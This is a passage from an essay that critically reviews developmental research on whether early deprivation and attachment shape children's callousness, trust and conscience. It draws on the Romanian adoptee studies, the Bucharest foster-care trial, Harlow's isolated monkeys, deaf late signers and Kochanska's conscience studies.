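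The difference between boys and girls is also uncertain. If the 95 children were split fairly evenly by sex and type of care, each group had only about two dozen members. With groups that small, a treatment that helps both sexes equally can easily produce a significant result in one and not the other. Pasalich and colleagues describe the effect as stronger in boys, but a second trial would be needed to confirm this. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* describes the Bucharest trial as the only randomised comparison of foster care with institutional care ever conducted.

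By about age 12, the children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in an institution. Their caregivers, who knew where they lived, filled in the questionnaire. A foster mother may have seen a quiet boy cry over a dead pet, while a staff member who looks after a dozen boys may think he is cold. If foster parents were just more generous judges, the girls' scores should have been lower too, but this argument works only if the difference between boys and girls is real.

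Humphreys and colleagues also examined which part of foster care made the difference. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers had filmed the children with their caregivers at 30 and 42 months and assessed the caregivers' warmth and their response to the child's distress. Response to distress helped explain the lower callousness of the boys in foster care, but warmth did not. This is plausible because a caregiver can be affectionate during play and still ignore crying, and a boy who is comforted when he falls can learn from that how to respond to another person's pain.

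As with IQ, though, the link with caregiving may not be causal. A boy who is easy to comfort may get more comfort and also grow up gentler. A foster mother who responded patiently to a crying three-year-old may also rate the child more generously on a questionnaire at age twelve.

### Callousness in the British adoptees

Parents of 135 adoptees in the British study completed the same questionnaire when the adoptees were about 15, and 117 of the teenagers rated themselves. Kumsta, Sonuga-Barke and Rutter (2012), in *Adolescent callous−unemotional traits and conduct disorder in adoptees*, report an average score of 26 from parents and 20 from the teenagers. Pasalich and colleagues compare these averages with suggested cut-offs for raised callousness. The parents' average was above the cut-off of 21 for parents' ratings, but the teenagers' average was below the cut-off of 24 for self-ratings.

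Kumsta and colleagues conclude that institutional deprivation can lead to callous-unemotional traits, but their results are weak evidence for this. They classed roughly the highest-scoring fifth of the sample as callous, so about a fifth would have qualified even if deprivation had no effect. The high scorers had not spent significantly longer in institutions than the rest, although the p-value of 0.08 doesn't rule out a real difference. The high scorers also had lower IQs (89 on average, compared with 98) and were more likely to have ADHD. A boy with ADHD could score as more callous because he doesn't work hard, without being any less kind.

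A later follow-up provides a better comparison. Kennedy, Kreppner and colleagues (2017), in *Adult disinhibited social engagement in adoptees exposed to extreme institutional deprivation*, report parents' ratings of the adoptees at ages 22 to 25. Adoptees with little or no deprivation averaged 19.6, so a cut-off of 21 is not very high. Those who had spent more than six months in an institution averaged about 25, a little under half a standard deviation higher. (Pasalich and colleagues estimate 29.4 for the longer-deprived group, but that figure does not fit the sizes of its two subgroups.) The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the two groups overlap a great deal.

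Psychologists distinguish two routes to callousness. Some children seem to react weakly to other people's emotions from the start, largely for genetic reasons. Others react strongly but learn to shut their feelings off after abuse or neglect, and they tend to be more anxious and depressed. A child who became callous in this second way might still care underneath. The adoptees in the British study may not fit either description. They had been neglected, but the teenagers with high callousness scores did not have significantly more anxiety or depression than the others. Kumsta and colleagues also think genes are unlikely to have had a strong influence on callousness in their sample.

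Whatever causes callousness, a short training course may not be enough to change it. Pasalich and colleagues describe a six-week compassion programme for American teenagers in foster care that made no significant difference to how callous the teenagers said they were.

### Is antisocial behaviour part of the pattern?

Antisocial behaviour is not part of the typical pattern after institutional deprivation. Conduct problems appeared later and less consistently than autism-like symptoms, inattention and overfriendliness with strangers.

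Sonuga-Barke and colleagues tracked conduct problems (dishonesty, fighting and defiance). When the adoptees were six, parents reported no more of these problems among those who had spent over six months in an institution than in the other two groups. At 11, parents reported somewhat more in the longer-deprived group than among Romanian adoptees who had left earlier (p = 0.04). This difference was no longer significant at 15, but when the adoptees were in their twenties, parents reported clearly more conduct problems in the longer-deprived group than in either of the others. The adoptees' own ratings showed no significant difference at 11, at 15 or in adulthood. Young people may play down their own misbehaviour. Parents may also judge a 24-year-old more harshly if he is unemployed and irritable at home, and the longer-deprived adoptees were unemployed much more often.

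Callousness did not usually come with serious misconduct either. Of 22 teenagers whom parents rated as highly callous, 19 did not have conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent and serious misbehaviour. The disorder affected 14% of the highly callous group and 4% of the rest, but only seven of the 120 teenagers had it, so the difference could be real or due to chance. In Bucharest, by contrast, children with higher callousness scores had more symptoms of conduct disorder.

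Kumsta and colleagues suggest that supportive adoptive families may have kept callous traits from turning into bad behaviour. If so, the adoptees' mostly good behaviour is not strong evidence that they cared about others as much as most people do. For example, a teenager may avoid hitting his brother only because his parents always notice.

### Trust and sharing

Games with real rewards have an advantage over questionnaires because they don't depend on what a parent thinks of the child. In *To trust or not to trust* (2017), 53 children adopted from institutions abroad and 33 non-adopted children played a game with coins at an average age of about 13. In each round, a player could share coins with a different anonymous peer, who might return a larger number or nothing. The children also played a computerised lottery with the same choices and odds, so a child who kept their coins only because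 they disliked risk should have avoided the lottery too.

The comparison children tended to share more with peers than they put into the lottery, and they kept sharing even after some peers gave nothing back. The adopted children shared less with peers than they put into the lottery, especially if they had been adopted after their first birthday, and they adjusted quickly to how the peers behaved. The researchers describe them as more mistrustful, but possibly also more accurate.

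Mistrust is mainly a belief about what other people will do. A girl who expects to be cheated may keep her coins even though she would like the other player to have some. But the comparison children's behaviour is harder to explain by beliefs alone. They went on sharing after watching peers keep the coins, perhaps because they were slow to learn, thought sharing was right, or liked being generous. If generosity was part of the reason, the adopted children may have been less generous. The game can't separate these explanations, because sharing could also make the player richer. The comparison children had also never been adopted, so adoption itself might explain some of the difference.

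A dictator game comes closer to measuring generosity, because one player divides something up and the other has no say. In *Family Income Affects Children’s Altruistic Behavior in the Dictator Game*, Chen, Zhu and Chen (2013) gave stickers to 469 four-year-olds in rural China and let them donate some to a friend or a stranger. The children gave more to friends, and poorer children gave more than richer ones. Many had parents who had moved to a city for work, but these children did not give significantly more or less than the others. They had lost the company of a parent, which is very different from growing up in a ward where a few nurses care for many babies.

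Losing parents does not always make children mistrustful, either. In *The Effect of Social Exclusion on Trust Among Youth Orphaned by HIV/AIDS*, orphans chose to trust another player 64% or 76% of the time, depending on whether they had just been left out, compared with 56% or 58% for other young people. If the mistrust of the children adopted from institutions does come from their early lives, it may be due more to conditions in the institutions than to the absence of parents.

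### The child who goes off with a stranger

Suppose a five-year-old girl leaves a playground hand in hand with a woman she met ten minutes ago. She may care no more about her parents than about anyone else, she may love them but have no fear of strangers, or she may not understand that people treat strangers differently from family. Only the first explanation comes close to a difference in values. If she scraped her knee and ran past three friendly adults to reach her father, that would be good evidence against it.

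Among the British adoptees, more than half of the overfriendly children (53%) were securely attached to their parents at age six, compared with 79% of the other children. In adulthood, any difference in attachment was too small to detect.

| Average score at 22 to 25 | Little or no deprivation | Over 6 months, not overfriendly | Over 6 months, overfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to mother (25 to 125) | 98.3 | 96.0 | 93.1 |
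| Autism-like symptoms (0 to 15) | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| Callousness (0 to 72) | 19.6 | 21.4 | 32.8 |

A lack of attachment therefore cannot explain most of the overfriendliness. Poor social understanding may explain more of it, because the overfriendly adults had many more autism-like symptoms. But nearly half of them reported at least some difficulty of this kind themselves, so some were aware of the problem. A general lack of caution is hard to reconcile with the coin game, in which children from institutions were more wary of their peers than other children were. However, the game involved different children, and being careful with money doesn't necessarily make someone careful about following strangers.

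The callousness scores are the most troubling figures in the table. The overfriendly adults scored almost a full standard deviation higher than others who had also spent more than six months in an institution. If the scores are accurate, many of these adults approach people eagerly without caring much about them. But parents reported on both traits, and a parent worn out by one problem may exaggerate another. Parents may also mistake not noticing for not caring. A son who talks cheerfully through his mother's bad news looks callous, but he may just have missed her expression. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, autistic boys had trouble working out what other people thought but reported normal concern for victims.

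A small clinical study that Pasalich and colleagues describe also suggests that overfriendliness alone does not make children callous. Of 20 children with attachment problems, 15 were both overfriendly and emotionally withdrawn, and all 15 had significant callous-unemotional traits. The other five were only overfriendly, and none had significant callous-unemotional traits. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a child who rarely shows emotion may count as both withdrawn and unemotional for the same behaviour.

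Of the 72 adults who had spent more than six months in an institution, 51 were not overfriendly. Their adoptive parents rated these 51, on average, about as caring as adoptees with little or no deprivation. Leaving out the overfriendly adults makes the rest look better, because people with one problem tend to have others. Even so, many people evidently had roughly ordinary concern for others after long deprivation, at least according to their adoptive parents. Long deprivation probably made a minority more callous, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from caregivers' ratings.

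A more convincing test would give people who grew up in institutions a chance to help somebody when helping means giving something up, with no reward and no parent watching. All 22 studies in the review by Pasalich and colleagues instead measured callousness with questionnaires, interviews or clinicians' checklists. Concern for others is also only one kind of value, and none of these measures covers what a person thinks about fairness, loyalty, ambition or God. Kennedy and colleagues gave the young adults a satisfaction scale, on which the overfriendly adoptees were as satisfied as everybody else. It includes a question about whether they have secured the important things in life, but none about what those things are.

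## Was the harm due to missing social contact or to general damage?

Parents' ratings suggest that long deprivation left a minority of the Romanian adoptees more callous than other people. The lack of a devoted caregiver early in life may have caused this, but the children also went hungry, caught infections and spent months in bare wards. A head injury can make a considerate man selfish, but we can't learn from the injury how he became considerate. Similarly, if the orphanages damaged the children's whole brains, we couldn't learn from any callousness that followed what values depend on.

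### The other possible causes

According to *Neurobiology and early human deprivation*, such institutions often fail to provide language and basic sensory experience, as well as good food and regular caregivers. The children may hear little adult speech, and staff may hardly ever hold them. Babies who lie all day between white walls and a white ceiling may see too few patterns for their vision to develop normally, a little like the kittens raised in darkness. Some children also suffer violence from staff or older children.

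Other differences could have existed before the children arrived. A mother who drank heavily during pregnancy may be more likely to give up her baby, and adoptive parents may pass over a baby who seems slow, so he stays longer. Case histories have the same problem, since Victor and Genie may both have been disabled from the start.

Different comparisons can rule out different causes:

| Possible cause | Comparison that could rule it out |
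|---|---|
| Genes, harm before birth, or selection of who stays | Random assignment to foster care |
| Hunger or untreated illness | Institutions with good physical care, or well-fed monkeys raised alone |
| Too little to see and hear | Monkeys that can see and hear others but not touch them |
| Too little language | Deaf children in caring families who meet sign language late |
| Violence | Children who suffered neglect but not violence |

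### What the Bucharest lottery rules out

Because the Bucharest trial assigned foster care by lottery, the children who received it and those who didn't should have had similar genes, prenatal conditions and earlier care, so these can't easily explain why the foster children did better. The researchers had also excluded children with signs of fetal alcohol syndrome, although milder exposure to alcohol may leave no visible signs.

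The difference between the lottery's two groups accounts for only part of the harm, though. At 18, for example, foster care had closed about nine points of a 30-point gap in average IQ. The rest could come from the time both groups spent in institutions, from genes or from events before birth.

Foster families also provided many things at once, including food, conversation, toys and affection. According to *A Comprehensive Multilevel Analysis of the Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, foster care improved physical growth by 0.28 of a standard deviation, less than half its effect on reactive attachment disorder. This weakly suggests that better food was not the main benefit, since growth might then have improved most. But stunted growth may be harder to reverse than a lack of attachment. *Severe deprivation in early childhood leads to permanent growth stunting* (Sonuga-Barke, Hanc and colleagues,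 2021) found lasting effects on height even among the children who went to Britain. Poor growth is also an imperfect sign of hunger, since severe neglect can slow a child's growth even when there is enough to eat.

### Hunger, birth weight and brain size in the British study

The British researchers could not assign children at random, so they checked other explanations, such as low birth weight, one at a time. Of the Romanian adoptees who had spent more than six months in an institution, 33% had weighed less than 2,500 grams at birth, compared with 22% of those who had left earlier and 12% of the British adoptees. The longer-deprived group therefore probably had a worse start than the British adoptees, but adjusting for birth weight did not change the results.

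Sonuga-Barke and colleagues knew little about whether the mothers had smoked, used drugs or been under stress. They argue that these exposures usually have much smaller effects than those they found, and that the date of the revolution largely determined when a child could leave. Their genetic check is less reassuring, because single genes of the kind they compared generally predict very little about who will develop ADHD or autism.

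The strongest sign of general damage comes from brain scans. For *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020) scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees and 21 of the British ones at about age 25. The Romanian adoptees' brains were 8.6% smaller on average, and each extra month of deprivation was associated with a further reduction of about 0.27%. The link with length of deprivation remained after the researchers adjusted for adult height, birth weight, weight on arrival in Britain, and a score combining many genetic variants associated with head size. They concluded that the causes were largely psychosocial.

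The argument that hunger did not cause the harm is not very convincing. About 69% of the Romanian children were severely underweight when they arrived, and the lighter ones tended to have smaller brains as adults. This correlation narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), which is hardly evidence that food made no difference. A child's weight also doesn't show whether the diet lacked nutrients a growing brain needs, such as iron.

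There is also a gap in the arithmetic. At 0.27% a month, it would take nearly 32 months of deprivation to make a brain 8.6% smaller, and most of the adoptees had left long before that. Perhaps the first months do far more harm than later ones, although children who left before six months mostly did well. Otherwise, something besides time in the institution probably accounts for part of the difference, and it could have happened before birth. (Mackes and colleagues considered ordinary differences in head size between Romanians and Britons, but these are much too small.)

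Brain size statistically accounted for about half of an 11-point difference in IQ and about a third of the difference in ADHD symptoms. It did not significantly account for autism-like symptoms, but the scanned groups hardly differed in those. The researchers did not run this analysis for overfriendliness or callousness, so it is unclear whether smaller brains were linked to either.

A brain that gets too little of the experience it needs may grow less without being injured, and Mackes and colleagues say that they cannot distinguish this from damage by stress. A second analysis, *A Prospective Study of the Impact of Severe Childhood Deprivation* (Mackes, Mehta and colleagues, 2022), found that white matter, which contains the long connections between brain regions, was reduced in volume in many places but had normal microscopic organisation. This fits reduced growth slightly better than widespread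 injury.

### Institutions with enough food

*Children in Institutional Care* (Van IJzendoorn, Palacios and colleagues, 2011) describes three levels of deprivation proposed by the psychologist Megan Gunnar. The worst institutions fail to meet children's needs for food and medicine. Others meet those needs but provide little stimulation or affection. The best provide everything except a lasting relationship with particular adults. Romania's orphanages in 1989 were among the worst, so children from the best institutions are a much better test of what a lack of relationships does.

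In the 1940s the psychoanalyst René Spitz compared babies in a clean, adequately supplied orphanage with babies cared for by their mothers in a prison nursery. McGill University's *History Module* reports that the prison babies walked and talked confidently in their second and third years, whereas only two of 26 orphanage children could walk and say a few words. But the orphanage babies also caught more infections and had very little to look at or do.

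Barbara Tizard's study of residential nurseries in London in the 1970s came closer to isolating the effect of relationships. The nurseries had good food, books and toys, but the staff changed constantly and managers discouraged them from getting close to any one child. By the age of four and a half, a child had typically had about 50 caregivers. The children's IQs were normal, but of the 26 who were still living there, ten sought attention indiscriminately from adults, eight were emotionally withdrawn, and only eight seemed to have a real attachment to anyone. Neither hunger nor a general lack of stimulation can explain this. Tizard did not assign children to nurseries at random, so their family backgrounds might explain part of it.

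Sonuga-Barke and colleagues also note that other researchers have found similar developmental problems in children from institutions that looked after them well. Overfriendliness therefore seems to depend much less on physical hardship than low IQ does. Callousness is harder to judge in this way, because Tizard's study predates the questionnaire used with the Romanian children.

### Monkeys that grew up alone

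After studying infant monkeys that clung to cloth mothers, Harlow raised others in closed chambers where they met no other animal. They had enough to eat, and the experimenters, not the monkeys' parents, chose which ones to isolate. Columbia University teaching notes describe the isolated monkeys as physically healthy but behaviourally devastated.

Harlow and Suomi (1971), in *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys*, describe monkeys that were isolated for their first six months and then met normal monkeys of the same age. The isolated monkeys rarely approached the others, did not join in play, and spent much of their time huddling, rocking or clasping themselves. The normal monkeys often attacked them without provocation. As adults, isolated monkeys were abnormal in their sexual behaviour, aggression and treatment of their own young.

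| Isolation | Company afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 months | Normal monkeys of the same age | Normal play within about a month |
| First 6 months | Normal monkeys of the same age | Little recovery, and mostly with other isolates |
| First 6 months | Normal monkeys 3 months younger | Nearly complete recovery by the age of one |
| First 12 months | Normal monkeys of the same age | No recovery; the attacks forced an end to the test after 10 weeks |
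| Starting after 18 months | Various | No comparable harm |

The loss of social contact probably did more harm than the loss of most sights and sounds in the chambers. Monkeys that lived alone in wire cages, where they could see and hear others, also behaved very abnormally. Some stared into space for long periods, and some bit their own arms and legs. Showing slides to isolated monkeys did little to protect them. The monkeys that never saw a face, but played with their masked caregivers every day, later got on well with other monkeys.

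Isolation can also make a monkey less healthy. *Early social deprivation in nonhuman primates* reports on rhesus monkeys, half of which had spent their first year in social deprivation. The deprived monkeys tended to die younger, even though both groups had lived in identical conditions after that year. Missing social contact can therefore cause general damage, so the two explanations do not always compete.

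### The younger "therapists"

Harlow and his colleagues at first considered the effects of six months' isolation permanent. But normal monkeys of the same age made poor companions for a frightened monkey that had been isolated, because they attacked it. Harlow and Suomi therefore chose three-month-old monkeys as companions, since monkeys that young still cling to others and are not yet aggressive.

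Four isolated males each met a younger female for two hours a day, three days a week. The isolates started by huddling in a corner, and the females responded by clinging to them. Within a week the isolates were clinging back, and within another week or so they had begun to play. After a month, pairs of isolates also met pairs of females in a playroom. By the age of one, the isolates explored and played almost as much as their companions, and had largely stopped rocking and huddling. *Monkey Psychiatrists* likewise reports that the disturbed behaviour had nearly disappeared within six months. (The treatment worked slightly in the other direction too, since the females began clasping themselves a little more.)

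In 1975 Melinda Novak and Harlow reported that even monkeys isolated for a year could recover a great deal with younger companions. Earlier monkeys isolated that long had failed to recover, evidently because of the companions they met as well as the damage they had suffered.

Young male rhesus monkeys wrestle and pretend to bite, while females mostly chase each other. The male isolates had met only females before they entered the playroom, yet they ended up playing mostly like normal males of their age. The females could not have taught them to wrestle. Two isolates in the playroom could have learned by practising on each other, but neither had ever seen it done. Company seems to have allowed this behaviour to develop without teaching it, much as running in the dark brings on a chick's preference for hens. The experiment had only four isolates and no untreated group alongside them, but no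 earlier isolates had recovered nearly as well.

Maternal behaviour is closer to concern for others than play is, and the results there are less encouraging. Many females that had grown up in isolation ignored or injured their first babies, and some killed them. The surviving babies kept struggling to cling to their mothers, and from about the fourth month, the mothers that had allowed this contact punished their babies less than normal mothers did. Most of these mothers treated their later babies adequately or well. Mothers that had ignored or abused their first baby for the full six months mostly treated the next one badly too. The babies may have brought out their mothers' care, as Harlow and Suomi thought, or the mothers that let their babies cling may have been less disturbed to begin with.

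### Deaf children who meet sign language late

Most deaf children have hearing parents who feed them, cuddle them and play with them but cannot sign fluently. If such a child also cannot hear speech well, the main thing missing is conversation. Studying late signers therefore isolates the effects of lacking language much better than studying orphanage children does.

Deaf children with hearing parents are usually late to understand that other people can have false beliefs. The story about hidden chocolate that Jones and colleagues used tests a similar ability, and most hearing children manage simple versions by about five. In 2007, Brenda Schick and colleagues reported on 176 deaf children aged roughly four to eight. Those with deaf parents did as well as hearing children, but those with hearing parents were clearly behind, even on tasks that used few words. Some of this gap might have a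 medical cause. Deaf children of deaf parents have usually inherited their deafness, while deafness in other children can come from an infection that may also harm the brain.

A comparison from Nicaragua largely avoids this problem. Deaf Nicaraguans had no common sign language until schools brought many deaf children together from the late 1970s. The first pupils created a simple one, and younger pupils made it richer. In 2009 Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported on signers from both generations, who completed picture stories in which a character held a false belief. The older signers were adults with years of ordinary social experience, but they used few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing, and mostly failed the task. The younger signers did better. Over the next two years, some of the older signers learned more of these signs and improved at the task. The groups were very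 small, but the improvement is hard to attribute to general brain damage or to a lack of company in infancy.

Some of the social trouble in children from institutions may therefore come from hearing too little conversation, but it is unclear whether this would also make them care less. Anouk Netten and colleagues (2015) compared 122 deaf and hard-of-hearing young people, aged about twelve on average, with hearing peers. The deaf and hard-of-hearing group reported less motivation to help and gave less support when an experimenter seemed upset, although they paid more attention to what had happened. They may have been less concerned, or they may not have known what to say. All of them used hearing aids or cochlear implants, so they are not typical of late signers.

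### Separating deprivation from threat

The psychologists Katie McLaughlin and Margaret Sheridan proposed in 2014 that researchers should distinguish deprivation from threat instead of adding up all of a child's misfortunes into one total. Deprivation means the absence of expected input, such as conversation and varied things to do, while threat means harm or the danger of harm. A child can experience a lot of one and little of the other. For example, a toddler who spends every day alone in front of a television is deprived, while a girl whose talkative, attentive father sometimes beats her is under threat.

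McLaughlin and Sheridan predicted that deprivation and threat would affect children differently. Without enough complex input, the brain should prune too many synapses in the association cortex, which would harm language and the ability to plan or hold things in mind. Threat should change regions such as the amygdala, making a child quicker to detect danger and slower to recover from fear. To test this, researchers measure both kinds of experience in the same children and estimate the effect of each while controlling for the other.

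The results partly fit the model. A 2021 meta-analysis by Dylan Johnson and colleagues found that deprivation was more closely related to poor working memory and self-control than threat was, but threat was related to both. Mackes and colleagues found no difference in the size of the amygdala, as the model predicts for children who mainly suffered deprivation. But they found no sign of a thinner cortex, and in one region it was thicker. An earlier study of the Bucharest children did find thinning, so it may be temporary or depend on which children researchers scan.

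Karen Smith and Seth Pollak (2021) argue that there is little evidence that the brain sorts experiences into deprivation and threat. Many children suffer both, and the same event can affect two children differently because they understand it differently. The distinction is particularly doubtful for babies. A baby who cries for an hour without anybody coming is missing expected care, but may also be terrified.

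The model also does not distinguish between a lack of talk, a lack of toys and a lack of affection. That may be reasonable for predicting working memory, but a child's values might depend on affection much more than on toys.

### Missed lessons or altered drives?

A lack of stable relationships probably caused most of the attachment problems and much of the overfriendliness. Both occur in well-fed children, foster care reduces both, and it isn't obvious how hunger would make a child overly friendly with strangers. Hunger, illness and harm before birth could much more plausibly have contributed to low IQ and inattention than to these social problems. Callousness falls between these two groups. If the result for boys in Bucharest holds up, family care reduced their callousness, and neither genes nor harm before birth can explain that reduction. But nobody has separated the effect of affection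 from the effects of everything else a family provides.

Even where missing social contact caused the harm, it may not have changed what the children's innate drives respond to. Suppose a girl walks past a crying classmate. She may feel nothing when others cry, which would suggest a weak or altered drive. Or the crying may upset her, but she has never learned that one child can comfort another, because nobody ever comforted her. In that case, she mainly needs someone to show her.

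The monkeys' recovery fits this second possibility better. If isolation had destroyed the males' drive to play, a few months with clinging females would hardly have restored it in its typical male form. The isolated mothers that came to tolerate their babies must also have kept some capacity for maternal care. Fear could have kept the monkeys from acting on these drives until harmless company made them less afraid.

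Many of the adoptees in Britain, on the other hand, were still overfriendly after twenty years in families that gave them plenty of chances to learn. Their drives may have changed, or some lessons may be much harder to learn late. The deaf adults who first encountered sign language after age nine still had trouble with simple sentences after decades of practice, and nobody supposes that they lacked the desire to communicate.

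## Does early attachment shape conscience and concern for others?

Most children in the Romanian orphanages had no particular adult to look after them. Children in families nearly always have one, but some parents respond to a crying child much more reliably than others. According to attachment theory, such differences affect how children later feel about and treat other people. If so, upbringing can shape values even without severe neglect.

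### Bowlby's affectionless thieves

The British psychiatrist John Bowlby began developing attachment theory while working with troubled children at a London clinic in the late 1930s. In 1944 he described 44 children who had come to the clinic because they stole and 44 who had come for other reasons. He called 14 of the thieves "affectionless". One of them, five-year-old Betty, kept stealing pennies. She had spent most of her life in foster homes and a convent school. After she came home, her mother said she looked "like a child who has just come in to play".

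Follan and Minnis reanalysed these cases in *Forty-four juvenile thieves revisited*. Of the 14 affectionless children, 12 had gone through a long early separation from their main caregiver, compared with 7 of the other 74, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But Bowlby knew the children's histories when he decided which of them were affectionless, which may have influenced his judgement. The 12 children had also moved repeatedly or suffered other hardships, such as a hospital stay without visits from their parents. Follan and Minnis suspect that maltreatment was a more important cause than separation. Betty's carers reportedly treated her harshly. Her mother also described her as difficult from birth, so her problems may not all have come from her upbringing.

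According to *From ethics of care to psychology of care*, Bowlby thought that losing a mother's care between about six months and three years could damage a child's ability to love and trust other people. He explained this with the internal working model, a set of expectations about oneself and other people. A boy learns that people help and that he is worth helping if his mother usually comes when he cries, and he learns the opposite if his crying brings nobody or brings anger.

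These expectations are beliefs, not values, so the theory needs a further step to explain concern for others.

### The Strange Situation

Bowlby's colleague Mary Ainsworth devised the standard test of a baby's attachment, which researchers usually carry out at between 12 and 18 months. In eight short episodes, a mother and baby enter an unfamiliar room, where the baby can explore the toys, and a stranger joins them. The mother leaves the baby with the stranger for about three minutes, returns, and then leaves the baby alone. The stranger comes back first, then the mother.

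The classification depends mainly on how the baby behaves when the mother returns, not on how much the baby cries when she leaves. As *Exploring Associations Between Infant Attachment, Maternal Sensitivity, and Attention to Maternal Emotion* describes, coders watch a video of the two reunions and rate how much the baby approaches the mother, stays close, resists her and avoids her. They rate disorganised behaviour separately, on a scale from 1 to 9. The last column of the table below gives the share of each pattern among the 560 children in *Disorganization, COMT, and Children's Social Behavior*. The coders could not classify the remaining 4%.

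| Pattern | Behaviour when the mother returns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | Greets her, takes comfort if upset, goes back to playing | 60% |
| Avoidant | Ignores her | 14% |
| Resistant | Seeks contact but kicks or turns away, and is hard to soothe | 9% |
| Disorganised | Freezes, or behaves in confused or contradictory ways | 13% |

A baby who is tired or has a cold may behave differently on another day. Coders don't always agree, either. In *Early Parenting and Infant–Parent Attachment*, two coders put 77% of infants in the same one of the four attachment categories. Errors like these make attachment look less closely related to later behaviour than it is.

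### Why a secure child might adopt a parent's aims

Some toddlers are eager to do what their parents want, while others give in only under pressure. One girl might put her blocks away cheerfully and carry on when her father leaves the room, while another stops as soon as hers looks away. The psychologist Eleanor Maccoby suggested that a good relationship with a parent could make a child eager to cooperate, and that this eagerness might be the beginning of a conscience.

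The psychologist Grazyna Kochanska has spent decades testing this idea. *Children's Conscience and Self-Regulation* (Kochanska and Aksan, 2006) proposes that when a parent and child respond to each other and enjoy each other's company, the child comes to expect pleasant time with the parent, is therefore happy to cooperate, and gradually adopts the parent's rules. In one of Kochanska and Aksan's studies, children who got on well with their mothers in the first two years enjoyed their mothers' company more in the third year, and those children followed rules better at about five. This held after the researchers adjusted for how the children had behaved earlier.

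On this account, the relationship makes children receptive but does not determine what they learn to value, so a girl who adores her father may adopt his prejudices as readily as his honesty.

### What children do when nobody is watching

Kochanska and Aksan draw on three long-term studies, each of about 100 families. The researchers mostly watched the children rather than relying on parents' reports. In one task, a mother tells her child not to touch some very attractive toys, then leaves the child alone with them. In another, the child has to keep doing a boring chore alone. In a third, the child plays a guessing game for a prize and can win only by cheating.

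To measure guilt, an experimenter shows the child an object that she says is special to her and asks the child to be careful. The object has a hidden fault and falls apart in the child's hands. The experimenter expresses mild regret and waits a minute while a camera records whether the child looks away, tenses up, confesses or apologises. She then leaves the room, comes back with an intact copy and reassures the child that everything is fine.

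Children who followed the rules in one situation tended to do so in others, and those who showed more guilt tended to behave better. Scores at one age typically had a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 with scores at the next, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Children of mothers who relied more on force, threats or anger showed less guilt and broke more rules. The link with rule-breaking remained after the researchers adjusted for how defiant the children were.

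None of these tasks cleanly measures concern for others. Leaving forbidden toys alone is obedience, and a child who tenses up over a broken object may feel sorry for its owner or fear getting into trouble. Fearful toddlers scored higher on guilt, as we would expect if the guilt measure partly picks up fear. The hypothetical dilemmas come closer to measuring values because they ask children to choose between their own interests and someone else's. Children who cooperated willingly with their mothers gave less selfish answers, although they gave up nothing by saying what a character should do.

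Attachment itself affected conscience less directly than the theory might suggest. Security at 14 months did not predict conscience at four and a half, but gentle, responsive parenting was more strongly linked to later conscience among securely attached children than among insecure ones. *Annual Research Review*, a survey of research on early conduct problems, describes a similar finding. Toddlers who were quick to anger got harsher discipline and later behaved worse, but only if their attachment was insecure.

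### Fearful and fearless children

Kochanska expected fearful children, who hang back from a stranger in a mask, to develop a conscience differently from fearless children, who walk straight up to him. A mild telling-off makes a fearful child uneasy enough to remember what she did wrong, but a shouting parent frightens her so much that she takes in little else. A fearless child barely notices a mild telling-off, and harsher punishment mostly makes him angry. He needs another reason to behave well, such as wanting to please a parent he likes.

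In *Multiple Pathways to Conscience for Children With Different Temperaments*, Kochanska (1997) followed 103 toddlers, of whom 99 returned at age four and 90 at age five. Gentle discipline predicted a stronger conscience at four among fearful children but not among fearless ones. For fearless children, secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted a stronger conscience at both four and five.

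*Children's Fearfulness as a Moderator of Parenting in Early Socialization* (Kochanska, Aksan and Joy, 2007) replicated the finding about fearless children in two further samples, of 106 and 102 families, but only for mothers and only with measurements from the child's second year. Kochanska's group later found the same pattern in about 200 families when they observed the relationship at age three, which counts against the second year being a sensitive period. Among fearless children in that sample, a closer relationship with the mother went with substantially less rule-breaking at four and a half, while among fearful children it made little difference. Again, there was no such pattern with fathers.

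This result is unlikely to be a fluke because it recurs in several samples, although the same group of researchers in the American Midwest collected all of them. The result matters for values because fearless children are more likely than others to become callous. A good relationship with a parent may therefore make the most difference to the children whose concern for others is most at risk. Averages across all children could also hide a fairly large effect on a few of them.

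### How well attachment predicts kindness

Several meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, show how closely attachment is related to children's treatment of other people.

| Outcome | Correlation with secure attachment | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Helping, sharing and comforting (mothers) | 0.19 | 4,611 |
| Helping, sharing and comforting (fathers) | 0.11 | 402 |
| Understanding others' feelings | 0.26 | Mostly adolescents |
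| Sharing others' feelings | 0.16 | Mostly adolescents |

The first two rows come from *A meta-analysis of child-parent attachment in early childhood and prosociality* (Deneault, Hammond and Madigan, 2022). A correlation of 0.19 is small. If we split children into a more secure half and a less secure half, about 56% of the more secure children and 44% of the less secure children would be more helpful than average.

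The other rows come from *The Relationship between Empathy and Attachment in Children and Adolescents* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022). Attachment was more closely related to understanding other people's feelings than to sharing them. Sharing feelings is closer to caring about others, since even callous people can understand what someone feels. Even this weaker link may be overstated, because most participants rated themselves, and teenagers who like to describe themselves favourably may report both a warm family and strong empathy. Across all kinds of empathy, the average correlation with attachment was 0.28 in published studies and 0.15 in unpublished ones.

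*Attachment in the Early Life Course* (Groh, Fearon and colleagues, 2017) summarises meta-analyses of children whose attachment researchers had observed when they were small. Secure children got on better with peers than insecure children, by 0.39 standard deviations, and had fewer problems such as aggression and defiance, by 0.31. The difference in these problems was larger when researchers observed the children directly (0.58) than when parents reported on them (0.22), so generous reports from parents probably don't explain it. But half of the studies of aggression had no more than about 50 children. Small studies often miss real effects, and if journals mostly publish the ones that find an effect, the average published effect will be too large.

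### Two large American studies

From 1975 to 1977, researchers in Minneapolis recruited 267 pregnant women who were using free health services. Nearly half were teenagers when they gave birth. The researchers observed the babies in the Strange Situation at 12 and 18 months and followed them to age 39.

In *The Predictive Validity of the Strange Situation Procedure*, Nivison, Caldo and colleagues (2023) analysed data on 220 participants from one study and 1,191 children from a second, which covered ten parts of the United States. They published their plan before starting, so they could not pick whichever analysis gave the most impressive result.

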